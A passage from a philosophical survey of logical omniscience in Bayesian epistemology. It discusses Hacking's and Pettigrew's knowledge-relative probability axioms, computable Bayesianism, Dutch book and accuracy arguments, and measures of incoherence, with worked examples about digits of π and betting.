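The defence has to explain why the ideal should include omniscience about logic but not about empirical facts such as the weather. The philosopher Richard Foley had objected that we might aspire to both perspectives, so there is no good reason to build only one of them into rationality. Smithies answers with an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close by and that being close to one is dangerous, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows about the danger, but has no idea that Kelly is near a cub. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger.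 Kelly has reasoned badly, whereas Cherry lacks a fact. Removing every lapse like Kelly's leads in the limit to logical omniscience, but doesn't require knowing every empirical fact.

This is convincing for a two-step inference in front of a bear. It is less convincing for a derivation with a googol steps, where nobody would call a person careless for missing the conclusion. Smithies accepts that we ordinarily judge the two cases differently, and explains the difference by separating ordinary standards, which allow for human limits, from ideal standards, which don't. Nobody can meet the ideal standards, but they still apply, just as jugglers ought to keep their balls in the air whether or not they can. "Ought" in this sense only compares a performance with a standard. Praise and blame involve a different sense of "ought", which does depend on what a person can do.

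If that is right, the non-computability proof does not undermine the ideal. Smithies concedes that the logical truths are undecidable, but an ideal that no human can reach is not obviously worse because no computer can reach it either. Some philosophers reject the ideal itself. They argue that even a flawless logician should lose some confidence in theorems after receiving strong evidence that their logical judgment is impaired, because ignoring that evidence would be dogmatic. Smithies holds that such evidence can stop a person from using their justification for believing a theorem but cannot take the justification away.

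Watson is a harder case for the defence because he needs advice. Smithies does offer a rule for ordinary standards: rank the options as an ideally rational person would, cross out those beyond the agent's capacities and take the best of the rest. An option is beyond an agent's capacities if the agent cannot choose it on the basis of good enough reasoning. Watson's top option is to give the right answer immediately, but he can't do that except by luck. Crossing it out leaves reading the note as the best option, which is the right result.

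But the rule doesn't determine how much Watson should pay for the note. Suppose the prize is ten dollars instead of survival, and some quick reasoning has given him a credence of 0.8 in "yes". Acting on this hunch is worth eight dollars to him, so he should pay at most two dollars for the note. An ideally rational person would know the answer, so the ideal ranking puts acting on the hunch either first or last, depending on whether it is correct. Calculating the two-dollar limit requires an intermediate credence, which is incompatible with the ideal.

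Smithies uses such credences too. Someone faced with 50 theorems and 50 refutable sentences, all too complicated to tell apart, should have a credence of 0.5 in each. Guessing would not improve these credences even if it moved them closer to the ideal values, because what counts is the quality of the reasoning. This seems correct, but it means that ordinary standards need their own account of which credences fit together, and the ideal does not contain one. The person who lacks a decimal of π and the statistician with the sample need such an account too. An ideally rational person would know the fair price of the ticket and would have no reason to sample, so learning what that person would do is little help to either of them.

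### Bayesians who can only compute

Recent work aims to keep the generality of an ideal theory while dropping the demands that no computer could meet. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) places this approach between the positions of Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends ideal theories because the alternatives have to decide which human failings to excuse. They usually excuse a small memory but not poor statistical reasoning, and Carr thinks that only convention separates the two. Thorstad replies that fixed features of an agent's mental architecture, such as working memory capacity, provide a principled way to decide which failings to excuse. Lopez-Wild objects that on Thorstad's view, what is rational varies from person to person. On Carr's view, Lopez-Wild argues, if everyone falls short of the ideal, a careful planner and someone who lives by horoscopes are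 both simply irrational.

The proposal limits agents to what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory, and it limits their obligations in the same way. It says that "if no computable agent can do it, then they ought not", meaning that they have no obligation to do it, not that they must avoid it. It follows that no real agent is required to be omniscient about arithmetic. The proposal also makes some requirements stronger. Lopez-Wild proves that, for nearly all the spaces of possibilities used in practice, every computable probability function is countably additive. For computable agents, this settles an old dispute about countable additivity.

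The coin example is consistent with this approach. Lopez-Wild calls a probability function over the whole numbers computable if it gives computable values to computable sets. The set of programs that stop is not computable, so the definition doesn't require its probability to be computable.

Most of the other results in this programme are about learning from observations. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) explains that, for agents with computable credences, the data streams that guarantee convergence to the truth are exactly those that are random in a precise algorithmic sense. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* is more pessimistic. It considers agents who try to continue a sequence of zeros and ones drawn from a countable family of possible sequences. Bayesian learning always succeeds at this if computation is unlimited, but it severely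 limits agents that have to be computable.

None of this helps Watson, because the agents in this programme have unlimited time to compute. With unlimited time, a computer can solve his logic problem and calculate the googolth digit of π, so the agents must still be certain of both answers, even though they are excused from knowing what is uncomputable. Watson hasn't done the calculation, and a theory that describes him has to let his credences depend on which calculations he has done.

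## How can the axioms be restated over what the agent knows?

A theory that fits Watson has to take account of what he has worked out so far. Ian Hacking's 1967 version of the repair uses the sentences the agent knows, while Richard Pettigrew's 2020 version uses the possibilities the agent has not yet ruled out.

### Hacking's axioms

Savage attaches probabilities to sets of states, so nobody in his theory can have different credences in two sentences that are true in the same states. This is too strict. The Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma are principles of set theory that look very different, though each implies the other given the remaining standard axioms. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* points out that before anyone had proved this, a person could reasonably have trusted one more than the other. Hacking allows for this by attaching credences to sentences instead.

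He calls a sentence personally possible for someone if that person does not know that it is false. The axioms then become:

1. No credence is below 0 or above 1.
2. If the agent knows that A is true, then P(A) = 1.
3. If "A and B" is not personally possible, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The condition in the third axiom means that the agent knows that A and B are not both true.

The restatement therefore depends on what counts as knowing. Hacking uses the word in what he calls the examiner's sense. An examiner who asks for the seventh decimal of π marks the answer and gives no credit for knowing a formula from which it follows. In this sense, a person can know A, know that A implies B, and still not know B because they have never put the two together. Philosophers say that such knowledge is not closed under inference. Hacking refused to require closure under even the simplest rules, because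 he thought such conditions "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge" (quoted in Skipper and Bjerring, *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*).

The suggestion on LessWrong uses only what the agent knows a priori, but personal possibility depends on knowledge of every kind. If a detective knows that either the butler or the maid committed a murder, but not both, the detective's credences in the two suspects should add up to 1. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, by Sinan Dogramaci, gives this example and argues that rules of this kind need not mention logic or necessity. The agent only needs to know that exactly one of the alternatives is true. On the a priori version, the detective gets the same result by first conditionalising on the evidence that eliminated everyone else.

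A drawback of the broader version is that it requires people to have credence 1 in everything they know. Most people would say they know where they parked their car, but few would bet their house on it to win a penny. Dogramaci accepts credence 1 for some everyday knowledge, such as that one has hands. Readers who find the requirement too strong can keep the a priori restriction without changing how the logic below works.

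### A scale of meanings for "possible"

Hacking sets out a scale of meanings for the word "possible". On the most lenient, a sentence is possible if it is not known to be false, and on the strictest, only if it is true. The standard theory needs a meaning somewhere in between. The axioms can keep the same form for every meaning. A sentence has credence 1 if its negation is impossible, and the credences of two sentences add if their conjunction is impossible. But the results are very different depending on the meaning, as the digit of π and the coin in the opaque box show.

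| A sentence is possible if… | Credence that the googolth digit is odd | Credence that the coin landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| the agent does not know that it is false | may be 0.5 | may be 0.5 |
| it is consistent with everything the agent knows | must be 0 or 1 | may be 0.5 |
| it is true | must be 0 or 1 | must be 0 or 1 |

Nobody proposes the last row as a theory of rational belief, because under it, being unsure about a coin in a closed box would be irrational. The middle row is the standard theory. It allows uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit, and its defenders need an argument for treating the two differently, such as Christensen's comparison of Kelly and Cherry.

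Each row of the table after the first credits the agent with more knowledge than they have, from all the consequences of what they know in the second row to every truth in the last. Hacking was wary of closure because a rule that counts the agent as knowing whatever follows by one simple step can be applied again to its own results, and enough repetitions lead from the first row to the second.

### What it takes to respect one entailment

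Under the standard axioms, if A entails B, then P(A) cannot be larger than P(B). The proof also works under Hacking's axioms, but only if the agent knows the logical facts used in the proof.

1. Suppose the agent knows that "A and not-B" is false. By the third axiom, P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). No credence exceeds 1, so P(A) + P(not-B) ≤ 1.
2. Suppose the agent also knows that "B and not-B" is false. By the third axiom again, P(B or not-B) = P(B) + P(not-B).
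3. Suppose, finally, that the agent knows that "B or not-B" is true. By the second axiom its credence is 1, so P(B) + P(not-B) = 1.
4. P(not-B) is therefore 1 − P(B). Putting this into the result of step 1 gives P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B).

The agent thus needs three pieces of knowledge to respect a single entailment, and only one of them is about the entailment. It needs six to show that two equivalent sentences must have equal credences, because it has to go through the proof in both directions.

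Some philosophers doubt the extra fact in step 3, although it looks too trivial to matter. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, they are not sure that "it is red or it is not red" is true. Suppose someone with this doubt knows that the patch is not both scarlet and not red. Hacking's axioms allow this person a credence of 0.3 in "scarlet", 0.2 in "red" and 0.2 in "not red". The person is more confident that the patch is scarlet than that it is red, despite knowing that it can't be scarlet without being red. That looks like a mistake whatever one thinks about borderline colours.

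*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* avoids this difficulty with a separate rule for entailment. If the agent can know that A and not-B are not both true, the agent should be at least as confident of B as of A. The rule requires only that one piece of knowledge and doesn't depend on "B or not-B".

Dogramaci adds a similar rule for sets of alternatives. The googolth digit of π has ten possible values, and the agent's credences in them should add up to 1. Deriving this from Hacking's axioms takes nine uses of the third axiom, each requiring the agent to know a different fact (for example, that the digit is not both "0 or 1" and 2), and then one use of the second. With the additional rule, the agent needs to know only that exactly one of the ten values is correct. A mathematician would leave both rules out of a list of axioms because they follow from the others. This theory has to include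 them because the agent may not know the intermediate steps.

Dogramaci's rules also depend on what the agent *can* know, meaning what the agent is in a position to know. This closes a loophole in Hacking's second axiom. Knowing something requires believing it, so a stubborn student who understands every line of a proof but refuses to believe the conclusion doesn't know it, and the axiom requires nothing of the student. Under the amended rule, the student should be certain of the conclusion because the student can know it.

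Dogramaci assumes that people can know what follows by a simple step, but cannot know something as remote as Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof. The rules apply only to sentences that the agent has considered or ought to have considered, so nobody has to form an opinion on whether birds fly or the moon is cheese. The amendment deals with the stubborn student, but it no longer relies only on what the agent actually knows, which puts it slightly lower in the table. How much lower depends on how many simple steps a person can be "in a position" to take.

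### Credences as weighted averages

Pettigrew starts from whole possibilities instead of single sentences. A personally possible world makes each sentence in which the agent has a credence true or false, so for the theory's purposes it is a list that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. These assignments don't have to obey logic. An assignment can make a contradiction true, or make a sentence and its negation both false (Staffel and De Bona 2023, *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*). An assignment remains open until the agent rules it out.

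Pettigrew's norm says that the agent's credences must be a weighted average of the open assignments. In symbols,

P(X) = λ₁v₁(X) + λ₂v₂(X) + … + λₙvₙ(X),

where v₁ to vₙ are the open assignments and the weights λ₁ to λₙ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Put more simply, the agent's credence in a sentence must equal the total weight of the open assignments that make it true, and one set of weights has to work for all the sentences. This is the ordinary method of spreading weight over consistent worlds, except that the agent may also put weight on inconsistent ones that they have not ruled out. Pettigrew defends the norm by adapting the usual arguments from betting and from the accuracy of credences.

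His example has three sentences, A, B and C. C is "A or B", but at first the agent has not noticed any connection between them. The agent then learns that C is "A or B", and later learns that A and B cannot both be true.

| A | B | C | At first | After learning that C is "A or B" | After learning that A and B exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | open | open | ruled out |
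| true | true | false | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| true | false | true | open | open | open |
| true | false | false | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | true | true | open | open | open |
| false | true | false | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | false | true | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | false | false | open | open | open |

With all eight assignments open, any credences satisfy the norm. Suppose the agent has credences of 0.3 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.1 in C. Treating the three sentences as independent and multiplying gives suitable weights. For example, the assignment in which A and B are true and C is false gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.135. The eight weights add up to 1 and reproduce the three credences. This method works for any three numbers between 0 and 1, so the agent may be less confident of "A or B" than of A alone.

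Once the agent knows what C says, only four assignments are left. C is true in three of them, where both A and B are true, only A is, or only B is. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the "both" assignment twice, so P(C) equals P(A) + P(B) minus the weight on "both". P(C) is therefore at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum. With credences of 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B, the agent can choose any value from 0.5 to 0.8 for C. For example, weights of 0.1 on "both", 0.2 on "only A", 0.4 on "only B" and 0.3 on "neither" give C a value of 0.7.

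When the agent learns that A and B exclude each other, it also rules out the assignment where both are true. P(C) is now exactly P(A) + P(B), which is 0.8. If A and B logically exclude each other, the standard theory would have required this equality from the start.

The example relies on the fact that credences, as averages, satisfy any equation between sums that the 1s and 0s satisfy in every open assignment. For anyone who understands "or" and "and", the value of "A or B" in every open assignment equals the value of A plus the value of B minus the value of "A and B". The norm therefore requires P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is a standard theorem of probability. Deriving it from Hacking's axioms takes longer, because the usual proof splits "A or B" into parts that exclude each other, and the agent has to know that every split is correct.

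This convenience has a drawback, because a set of open assignments combines everything the agent has ruled out on different occasions. Pettigrew considers the objection that his norm replaces logical omniscience with a personal kind of omniscience, in which people must be certain of whatever is true in all their open assignments. He replies that a sentence is true in all of them only if the agent's own thinking has ruled out every assignment where the sentence is false, and that this cannot happen without the agent realising it.

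That seems too optimistic. Each clue in a logic puzzle rules out some arrangements, and the last clue may leave only one. A person who has understood every clue may still not know which one remains, yet the norm requires them to be certain of it.

### Knowing and ruling out

Pettigrew avoids defining personal possibility in terms of knowledge, partly because some philosophers doubt that people have all-or-nothing states such as belief and knowledge in addition to their credences. In his version, people rule out worlds by observing, reasoning, having insights, reacting emotionally or thinking in any other way that works. He mostly leaves open when such a process succeeds, but he sketches one answer. On this answer, if a process leaves the agent with a set of worlds, and is reliable in the sense that this set usually contains the actual world, then the agent has ruled out every world outside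 the set.

The two versions can give different results when a reasoner makes a mistake. A flawed proof doesn't give knowledge, even when its conclusion is true. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was flawed, so the mathematicians who accepted it in the summer of 1993 did not know the theorem, and Hacking's axioms allowed them to doubt it. But checking a proof is generally reliable. If it counted as reliable on this occasion, then by Pettigrew's sketch those mathematicians had ruled out every world in which the theorem is false, and they had to be certain of it.

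Both results have drawbacks. Pettigrew's sketch would forbid caution that turned out to be wise. Hacking's axioms make the permitted credences depend on an error that nobody had found, so a mathematician could not have known at the time whether the second axiom applied.

### What the repair gives up and what it needs

The most obvious loss is that equivalent sentences no longer automatically have equal credences. In the standard theory, events form a Boolean algebra, so "A or B" and "B or A" are the same event, as are A and "not-not-A", and either description can replace the other in a calculation. Under the repair, these are different sentences until the agent recognises that they are equivalent. Even the rule that P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 holds only for an agent with the relevant knowledge, and a contradiction can have a credence above 0 if the agent has not recognised it as one.

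The same credences can therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another with the same observations. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times must be certain of it, while a student who has just seen it for the first time need not be. This matches ordinary judgments better than the standard theory does. It also means that checking a set of credences for consistency requires information about the person who holds them.

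The repair needs two things that Savage's theory did without. One is a stock of sentences or something similar, since sets of consistent worlds cannot distinguish between equivalent statements. But animals and small children apparently have degrees of confidence without having a language. Pettigrew responds by using sentences only as convenient stand-ins. His theory works with any objects of credence that each personally possible world makes true or false. Schwarz raises a related concern that realistic models of belief should not assume that people store information as sentences.

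The restated theory also needs a record of what each agent knows or has ruled out at each time. Standard Bayesians already need a record of the agent's evidence, but they can treat logic as the same for everyone. In the restated theory, the logical part of the record varies from person to person, and neither Hacking's axioms nor Pettigrew's norm determines what it contains.

### Can anyone break the rules?

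*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* objects that the record can excuse any credences if it is flexible enough. The objection is to a view of the philosopher Robbie Williams, which, like Pettigrew's, limits people's credences by how they think the world might be. Dogramaci imagines someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow, 0.5 in snow and 0.75 in "rain or snow". This person seems to have added up wrongly. But an observer could conclude instead that the person thinks it might both rain and snow, and gives "both" a weight of 0.25, which makes the credences add up correctly. Dogramaci holds that this second description is always better, because nobody should call a person irrational when the only alternative is to credit them with another possibility. If so, no one ever breaks the rules, so the rules don't constrain anyone's credences.

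Suppose the person in Pettigrew's example has a credence of 0.1 in "rain or snow". Adding the possibility of both rain and snow won't make this credence allowable, because anyone who understands the sentence must give it at least 0.5. But the observer can suppose that the person has not noticed that the sentence is made up of "rain" and "snow". All eight assignments of truth values to the three sentences are then possible, so this strategy can allow any combination of credences.

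Pettigrew replies that the norm can require someone to be certain of a sentence even if there is no sentence that everyone must be certain of. For any sentence, there could be somebody who has not ruled out its falsehood. But Pettigrew has taught logic for years and has often proved the formula that if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p. He has therefore ruled out every assignment in which it is false, so the norm requires him to be certain of it. Normally, his reasoning would also make him certain. But ruling out assignments and forming credences are separate processes, and if something went wrong between them and left him with a credence of 0.5, he would be breaking the norm.

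This reply succeeds if the proofs Pettigrew has worked through determine what he has ruled out, because an observer who knows about those proofs cannot then excuse his credence of 0.5 by adding more possibilities. But if what he has ruled out depends on what he is now inclined to treat as possible, his credence of 0.5 is itself a reason to think he has not ruled out the formula's falsehood, and Dogramaci's charge stands.

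Dogramaci says a defender of Williams's view would need limits on people's possibilities that do not come from the probability rules. In comments on Dogramaci's paper, Williams suggested one such limit, that a person who accepts classical logic has only classical possibilities. But he acknowledged that anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem. Basing the limits on a record of the reasoning a person has actually done avoids this result, because most people who accept classical logic have never worked through a proof of the theorem.

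Dogramaci prefers to rely on knowledge for much the same reason. A student who has followed a proof in a logic class can sincerely say that the conclusion might be false. On Williams's view, saying so may excuse the student's doubt, but it does not change what the student is in a position to know. Staffel and De Bona think the charge of emptiness is serious for credences at a single time but less so for changes in credence, where the observer's excuse has to fit the person's credences both before and after they learn something.

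Even if people can break the rules, the rules may be too weak. Skipper and Bjerring call Hacking's principles "extremely weak" and endorse the philosopher Ellery Eells's complaint that a person counts as rational under them as long as they are unaware of any incoherence. Someone who has never thought about how "rain or snow" is related to "rain" can be more confident of "rain" than of "rain or snow" without violating Hacking's axioms or Pettigrew's norm. This person is excused for the same reason as someone who cannot compute a distant digit of π, although the first needs only a moment's thought and the second needs a computer that nobody could build.

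## Do the arguments for the axioms still work?

Philosophers have two main arguments that credences should satisfy the standard axioms. In the Dutch book argument, Ramsey and de Finetti claim that anyone who breaks the axioms will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. In the accuracy argument, introduced in 1998, James Joyce claims that for anyone who breaks the axioms, some other set of credences is certain to be closer to the truth. A person with a credence of 0.5 in "the googolth digit of π is odd" breaks the standard axioms. If both arguments hold as usually stated, the repair permits credences that other people can exploit and that are needlessly inaccurate.

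### A sure loss

The Dutch book argument starts by linking credences to prices. As Pettigrew puts it, someone with credence p in a sentence should pay any price below p dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.6 that the googolth digit is odd and 0.6 that it is even. The bettor will pay 59 cents for a ticket on each, or $1.18 in total. Exactly one ticket wins and pays $1, so the bettor loses 18 cents. The bookmaker doesn't need to know the digit to guarantee this profit. The knowledge-relative axioms forbid these credences too.

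Now suppose the bettor has a credence of 0.5 in each. If the digit is odd, a ticket on "even" is worthless in every logically possible world, yet the bettor will pay 49 cents for it. That single purchase is a Dutch book by the usual definition. If the digit is even, the same is true of a ticket on "odd". So the bettor is open to a sure loss either way, but a bookmaker would have to know which ticket to sell, and nobody can calculate the digit.

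### De Finetti's theorem

Whether a loss is certain depends on which worlds count. De Finetti proved a theorem that covers any set of worlds that each give every sentence in question the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). A person's credences permit bets that together lose at every one of these worlds if and only if the credences are not a weighted average of the truth values at those worlds.

The short half of the proof shows that if P is a weighted average of the truth values, no combination of tickets bought and sold at fair prices loses money at every world. A $1 ticket on X, bought at the fair price P(X), gains v(X) − P(X) at a world where X has the value v(X). The weighted average of v(X) is P(X), so the average gain, using the same weights, is zero. The average gain is also zero for any combination of tickets bought and sold, so the gain cannot be negative at every world.

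The other half is geometric. We can treat the credences in n sentences as the coordinates of a point. The weighted averages of the lists of truth values fill a solid whose corners are those lists. If the point lies outside the solid, a flat surface separates the two, and the surface's equation gives the stakes of a losing set of bets.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in "snow" and 0.1 in "rain or snow". They will buy a ticket on "snow" for 50 cents and sell one on "rain or snow" for 10 cents, which leaves them down 40 cents before any ticket pays out.

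| "Snow" | "Rain or snow" | Result for the bettor |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | loses $0.40 |
| false | true | loses $1.40 |
| false | false | loses $0.40 |
| true | false | gains $0.60 |

The last row is logically impossible, and the bettor loses money in each of the other three. But a bettor who has not noticed how the two sentences are related has not ruled out the last row, so to them the bets are an ordinary gamble that might win 60 cents.

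If the set contains exactly the logically possible worlds, the theorem supports the standard axioms. If the set instead contains the worlds that the person has not ruled out, the theorem supports Pettigrew's norm, and the fifty-fifty bettor is safe. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a defender of omniscience needs a separate argument that only logically possible worlds count.

### Which worlds count?

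Pettigrew argues for using the personally possible worlds because he thinks a choice is irrational when something else is better from the person's own limited perspective, not just from a better-informed one. If only the actual world counted, anyone who lost a sensible bet on a coin would be irrational for not having taken the other side. Counting every metaphysically possible world (roughly, every way things could really have been) is still too strict. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on the usual account of names no possible world contains Orwell as a different man from Blair. A reader of *Animal Farm* who doubts that Orwell was Blair would then face a sure loss, though the reader merely lacks a piece of information.

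The Orwell example comes from Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, who thinks both arguments fail because the set of worlds can be chosen freely. If the set is the worlds where the agent has their actual credences, anyone unsure of their own credences is open to a Dutch book. If the set is empty, everyone is, because an empty set contains no world where a bet doesn't lose. Mahtani argues that people pick the reading that makes the agents they already consider irrational come out as irrational, which begs the question against anyone who disagrees about those agents.

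The charge partly succeeds against Pettigrew, who rejects the stricter sets because their verdicts seem wrong to us. He also gives a general reason, that rationality means doing one's best with limited resources, and this applies even to people nobody has yet judged. But a defender of ideal standards would not accept it as an account of ideal rationality.

Defenders of the standard axioms face a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that even the textbook statement of the axioms involves a choice about which truths require certainty. These can be only the truths of propositional logic, all logical truths, or all necessary truths. Betting arguments alone cannot show which version is right.

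### Closeness to the truth

The accuracy argument is about distance from the truth rather than money. A common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, so lower scores are better. The person with credences of 0.5 in "snow" and 0.1 in "rain or snow" could switch to 0.3 in both. This would lower the score in every logically possible case: from 1.06 to 0.98 if both sentences are true, from 1.06 to 0.58 if only "rain or snow" is true, and from 0.26 to 0.18 if both are false.

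In the impossible case, where "snow" is true and "rain or snow" is false, the score rises from 0.26 to 0.58, so switching is not guaranteed to help someone who has not ruled out that case. Pettigrew relies on a 2009 theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues, a close counterpart of de Finetti's. For any set of worlds, some alternative credences are more accurate at every world in the set exactly when the original credences are not a weighted average of the truth values at those worlds. The theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous measure that adds up a score for each sentence and gives each credence a better expected score than any alternative, when the expectation is calculated using that credence.

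Someone with credences of 0.5 in "odd" and "even" is in the same position. Credences of 1 and 0 would be more accurate if the digit is odd, and 0 and 1 if it is even, but the person cannot tell which it is. No single alternative is more accurate in both cases.

### An opponent who knows no more than you

Hacking kept the Dutch book argument but made two changes. Bets pay out only when someone finds out the answer, and a person's credences are incoherent only if an opponent who knows no more than that person can be sure of winning.

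Limiting the opponent's knowledge has an obvious appeal. Someone who has looked into the opaque box can take money from a person with a credence of 0.5 in heads, and nobody thinks this makes the person irrational. The traditional argument already forbids the opponent to use extra facts about the world, but it doesn't limit the opponent's logic. Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that the traditional opponent needs only enough logical and mathematical skill to spot that the credences break the axioms. For the googolth digit, this requires a calculation that no one can carry out. Hacking treats logical and factual knowledge alike, so an opponent who had somehow computed the digit would have the same unfair advantage as one who had looked into the box.

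Because of this limit, Eells complains that Hacking excuses anyone who does not know they are incoherent. An opponent who knows no more than that person does not know this either and cannot tell which bets to offer.

Suppose the bettor with a credence of 0.6 in both "odd" and "even" has never added the two numbers. Hacking's axioms still forbid these credences, because they add up to a credence of 1.2 in "odd or even". But an opponent who hasn't added them either cannot be sure of winning, so the bettor passes the betting test. The test is therefore weaker than the axioms it was supposed to justify. Hacking could let the opponent do some easy arithmetic, but he would then need to say how much, and why the bettor should not be held to the same standard on everything else.

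Pettigrew's version avoids this form of the objection. In his version, probabilities fail if the bets based on them together lose at every world the bettor has left open, whether or not anyone has noticed. The bettor has left open only "odd but not even" and "even but not odd", so probabilities of 0.6 for odd and 0.6 for even fail.

The two versions also differ over the logic puzzle whose clues leave only one possible arrangement. Hacking's axioms allow a solver who has not yet put the clues together to accept a bet that loses in that arrangement. An opponent who started with the same information but has put the clues together can then win for certain, so meeting Hacking's axioms does not protect a bounded agent from every sure loss. Meeting Pettigrew's norm protects the agent from bets that lose in every case left open, but it may require a good deal of logic.

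### When does a bet on mathematics pay?

A Dutch book also needs definite payoffs. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2019) describes de Finetti's game, in which a moderator settles each bet according to the actual state of the world. The sixth decimal of π is 2 in every state, so a bet that it is 7 can never pay. Pettigrew can stipulate that the bet pays at an impossible world where the decimal is 7, but it is unclear what winning such a bet would mean.

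Under Hacking's rule, bets pay when the answer is discovered, so they depend on events that people can picture. For example, a computer might print a 2 or a 7, and someone who has not done the calculation can prepare for both.

The price of a ticket then depends partly on the chance that anyone finds out the answer. Nobody will compute the googolth digit, so a ticket on "odd" is worth almost nothing, even to someone with a credence of 0.5 in it. Refunding the price of any ticket that is never settled would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a conjecture says that every whole number has a certain property, and the only known way to test it is to check numbers one at a time. The search might find a counterexample, but it can never confirm the conjecture. With refunds, a ticket against the conjecture either wins or costs nothing, so even someone who is nearly certain of the conjecture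 should be willing to pay any price below a dollar for it. The price no longer measures the bettor's credence that the conjecture is false.

The accuracy argument avoids this problem because it involves no payments. It still requires truth values at impossible worlds, but a person can compare "if it is 2" with "if it is 7" without assuming that anyone will ever check.

### Measuring incoherence instead

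Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane accept that a credence of 0.5 about a digit of π is incoherent, but they ask how incoherent it is. De Finetti's test only classifies credences as coherent or incoherent, so it doesn't distinguish a person who rounds their credences to ten decimal places from one who rounds them to two or makes them up.

The size of the sure loss can't measure incoherence by itself, because an opponent can double the loss by doubling every bet. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets, which they measure in several ways. A bettor who gives probability 0.6 to heads and 0.6 to tails would consider $1.20 a fair price for two $1 tickets, one on each side of the coin. Only one ticket can win, so the bettor loses 20 cents however the coin lands.

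- Dividing by the total the bettor could lose on the separate tickets ($1.20) gives a rate of about 0.17.
- Dividing by the total the opponent could lose on them (80 cents) gives 0.25.
- Dividing by the total stakes ($2) gives 0.1, which is the neutral rate.

The neutral rate suits mathematical constants best. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that the sixth decimal of π is 2. They will sell a $1 ticket on it for 10 cents and then have to pay out $1, losing 90 cents. The neutral rate divides this loss by the $1 stake to give 0.9, the distance between the credence of 0.1 and the truth value of 1. With a credence of 0.99, the rate would be only 0.01. Dividing by the most the bettor could lose gives a rate of 1 in both cases, because in a bet on a constant that amount is also what the bettor is certain to lose. But Schervish and colleagues found no practical interpretation for the neutral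 rate, while the other two rates correspond to the money each player would have to deposit to cover their bets.

This approach can also handle learning. The statistician who estimated 2/π by picking points in a circle needed Good's Stooge to keep the constant's identity secret. Here the statistician can know what the constant is and still begin by spreading credence evenly over its values. The initial estimate of 2/π is 0.5, which is off by 0.137, so its neutral rate of incoherence is 0.137. After 6,400 hits in 10,000 points, ordinary conditionalisation gives an estimate of about 0.640, and the rate drops to 0.003. More generally, Seidenfeld and colleagues report that the neutral rate almost surely tends to zero as data accumulate under suitable conditions, which include coherent probabilities for the data given each value of the unknown quantity.

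### Adding a credence without making things worse

Incoherent people need some way to form new credences. The usual expectation formula multiplies each possible value by its credence and adds the results. For a sentence like "the digit is odd", it adds the credences in the five odd digits. Schervish and colleagues worked out when an incoherent person can adopt a new credence without raising the rate.

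The usual formula is not always safe. Suppose exactly one of three cases must hold and a person has a credence of 0.2 in each. An opponent can buy a $1 ticket on each case for 60 cents in total and collect $1, so the neutral rate is the 40-cent profit divided by three tickets, or about 0.13. The formula gives "the second or the third" a credence of 0.4. The opponent can then make the same profit with two tickets, one on "the first" and one on "the second or the third", which raises the rate to 0.2. If we instead divide by what the opponent could lose, the rate is 0.40 divided by 0.60 with either set of tickets, and any credence from 0.4 to 0.8 in "the second or the third" is safe. If we divide by what the bettor could lose, the safe range narrows to 0.6 to 0.8. The credence must then exceed the formula's value by at least 0.2, which is half the amount by which the three original credences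 fall short of 1.

If someone's credences in the ten possible digits add up to 1, using the formula does not raise the neutral rate. With a credence of 0.1 in each digit, the rate is 0.9. The formula gives "the digit is odd" a credence of 0.5, which is 0.5 from the truth whatever the digit is, so the rate stays at 0.9. If someone's credences in three exclusive cases add up to less than 1, they can also use the usual ratio rule to set conditional betting odds between two of the cases without raising the rate that divides by the opponent's possible losses. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to bet like a coherent Bayesian even if one is not coherent.

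### What each side must concede

Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent credences under Hacking's proposal. Some of it does, because anyone who knows that "odd" and "even" exclude each other still makes a mistake by giving each a credence of 0.6, but not by giving each 0.5. However, supporters of the proposal have to concede that the distinction now depends on the person, that a Dutch book will not persuade someone who disagrees about which possibilities are open, and that the bets may have no payoff anyone could collect.

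Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane have to concede that people often cannot work out how incoherent they are. For a single mathematical sentence, the neutral rate of incoherence is the same as the credence's inaccuracy. A credence of 0.1 that the googolth digit is 7 has a rate of 0.9 if the digit is 7 and 0.1 if it isn't. A reckless guesser who is completely certain therefore gets the best possible score, zero, if the guess happens to be right.

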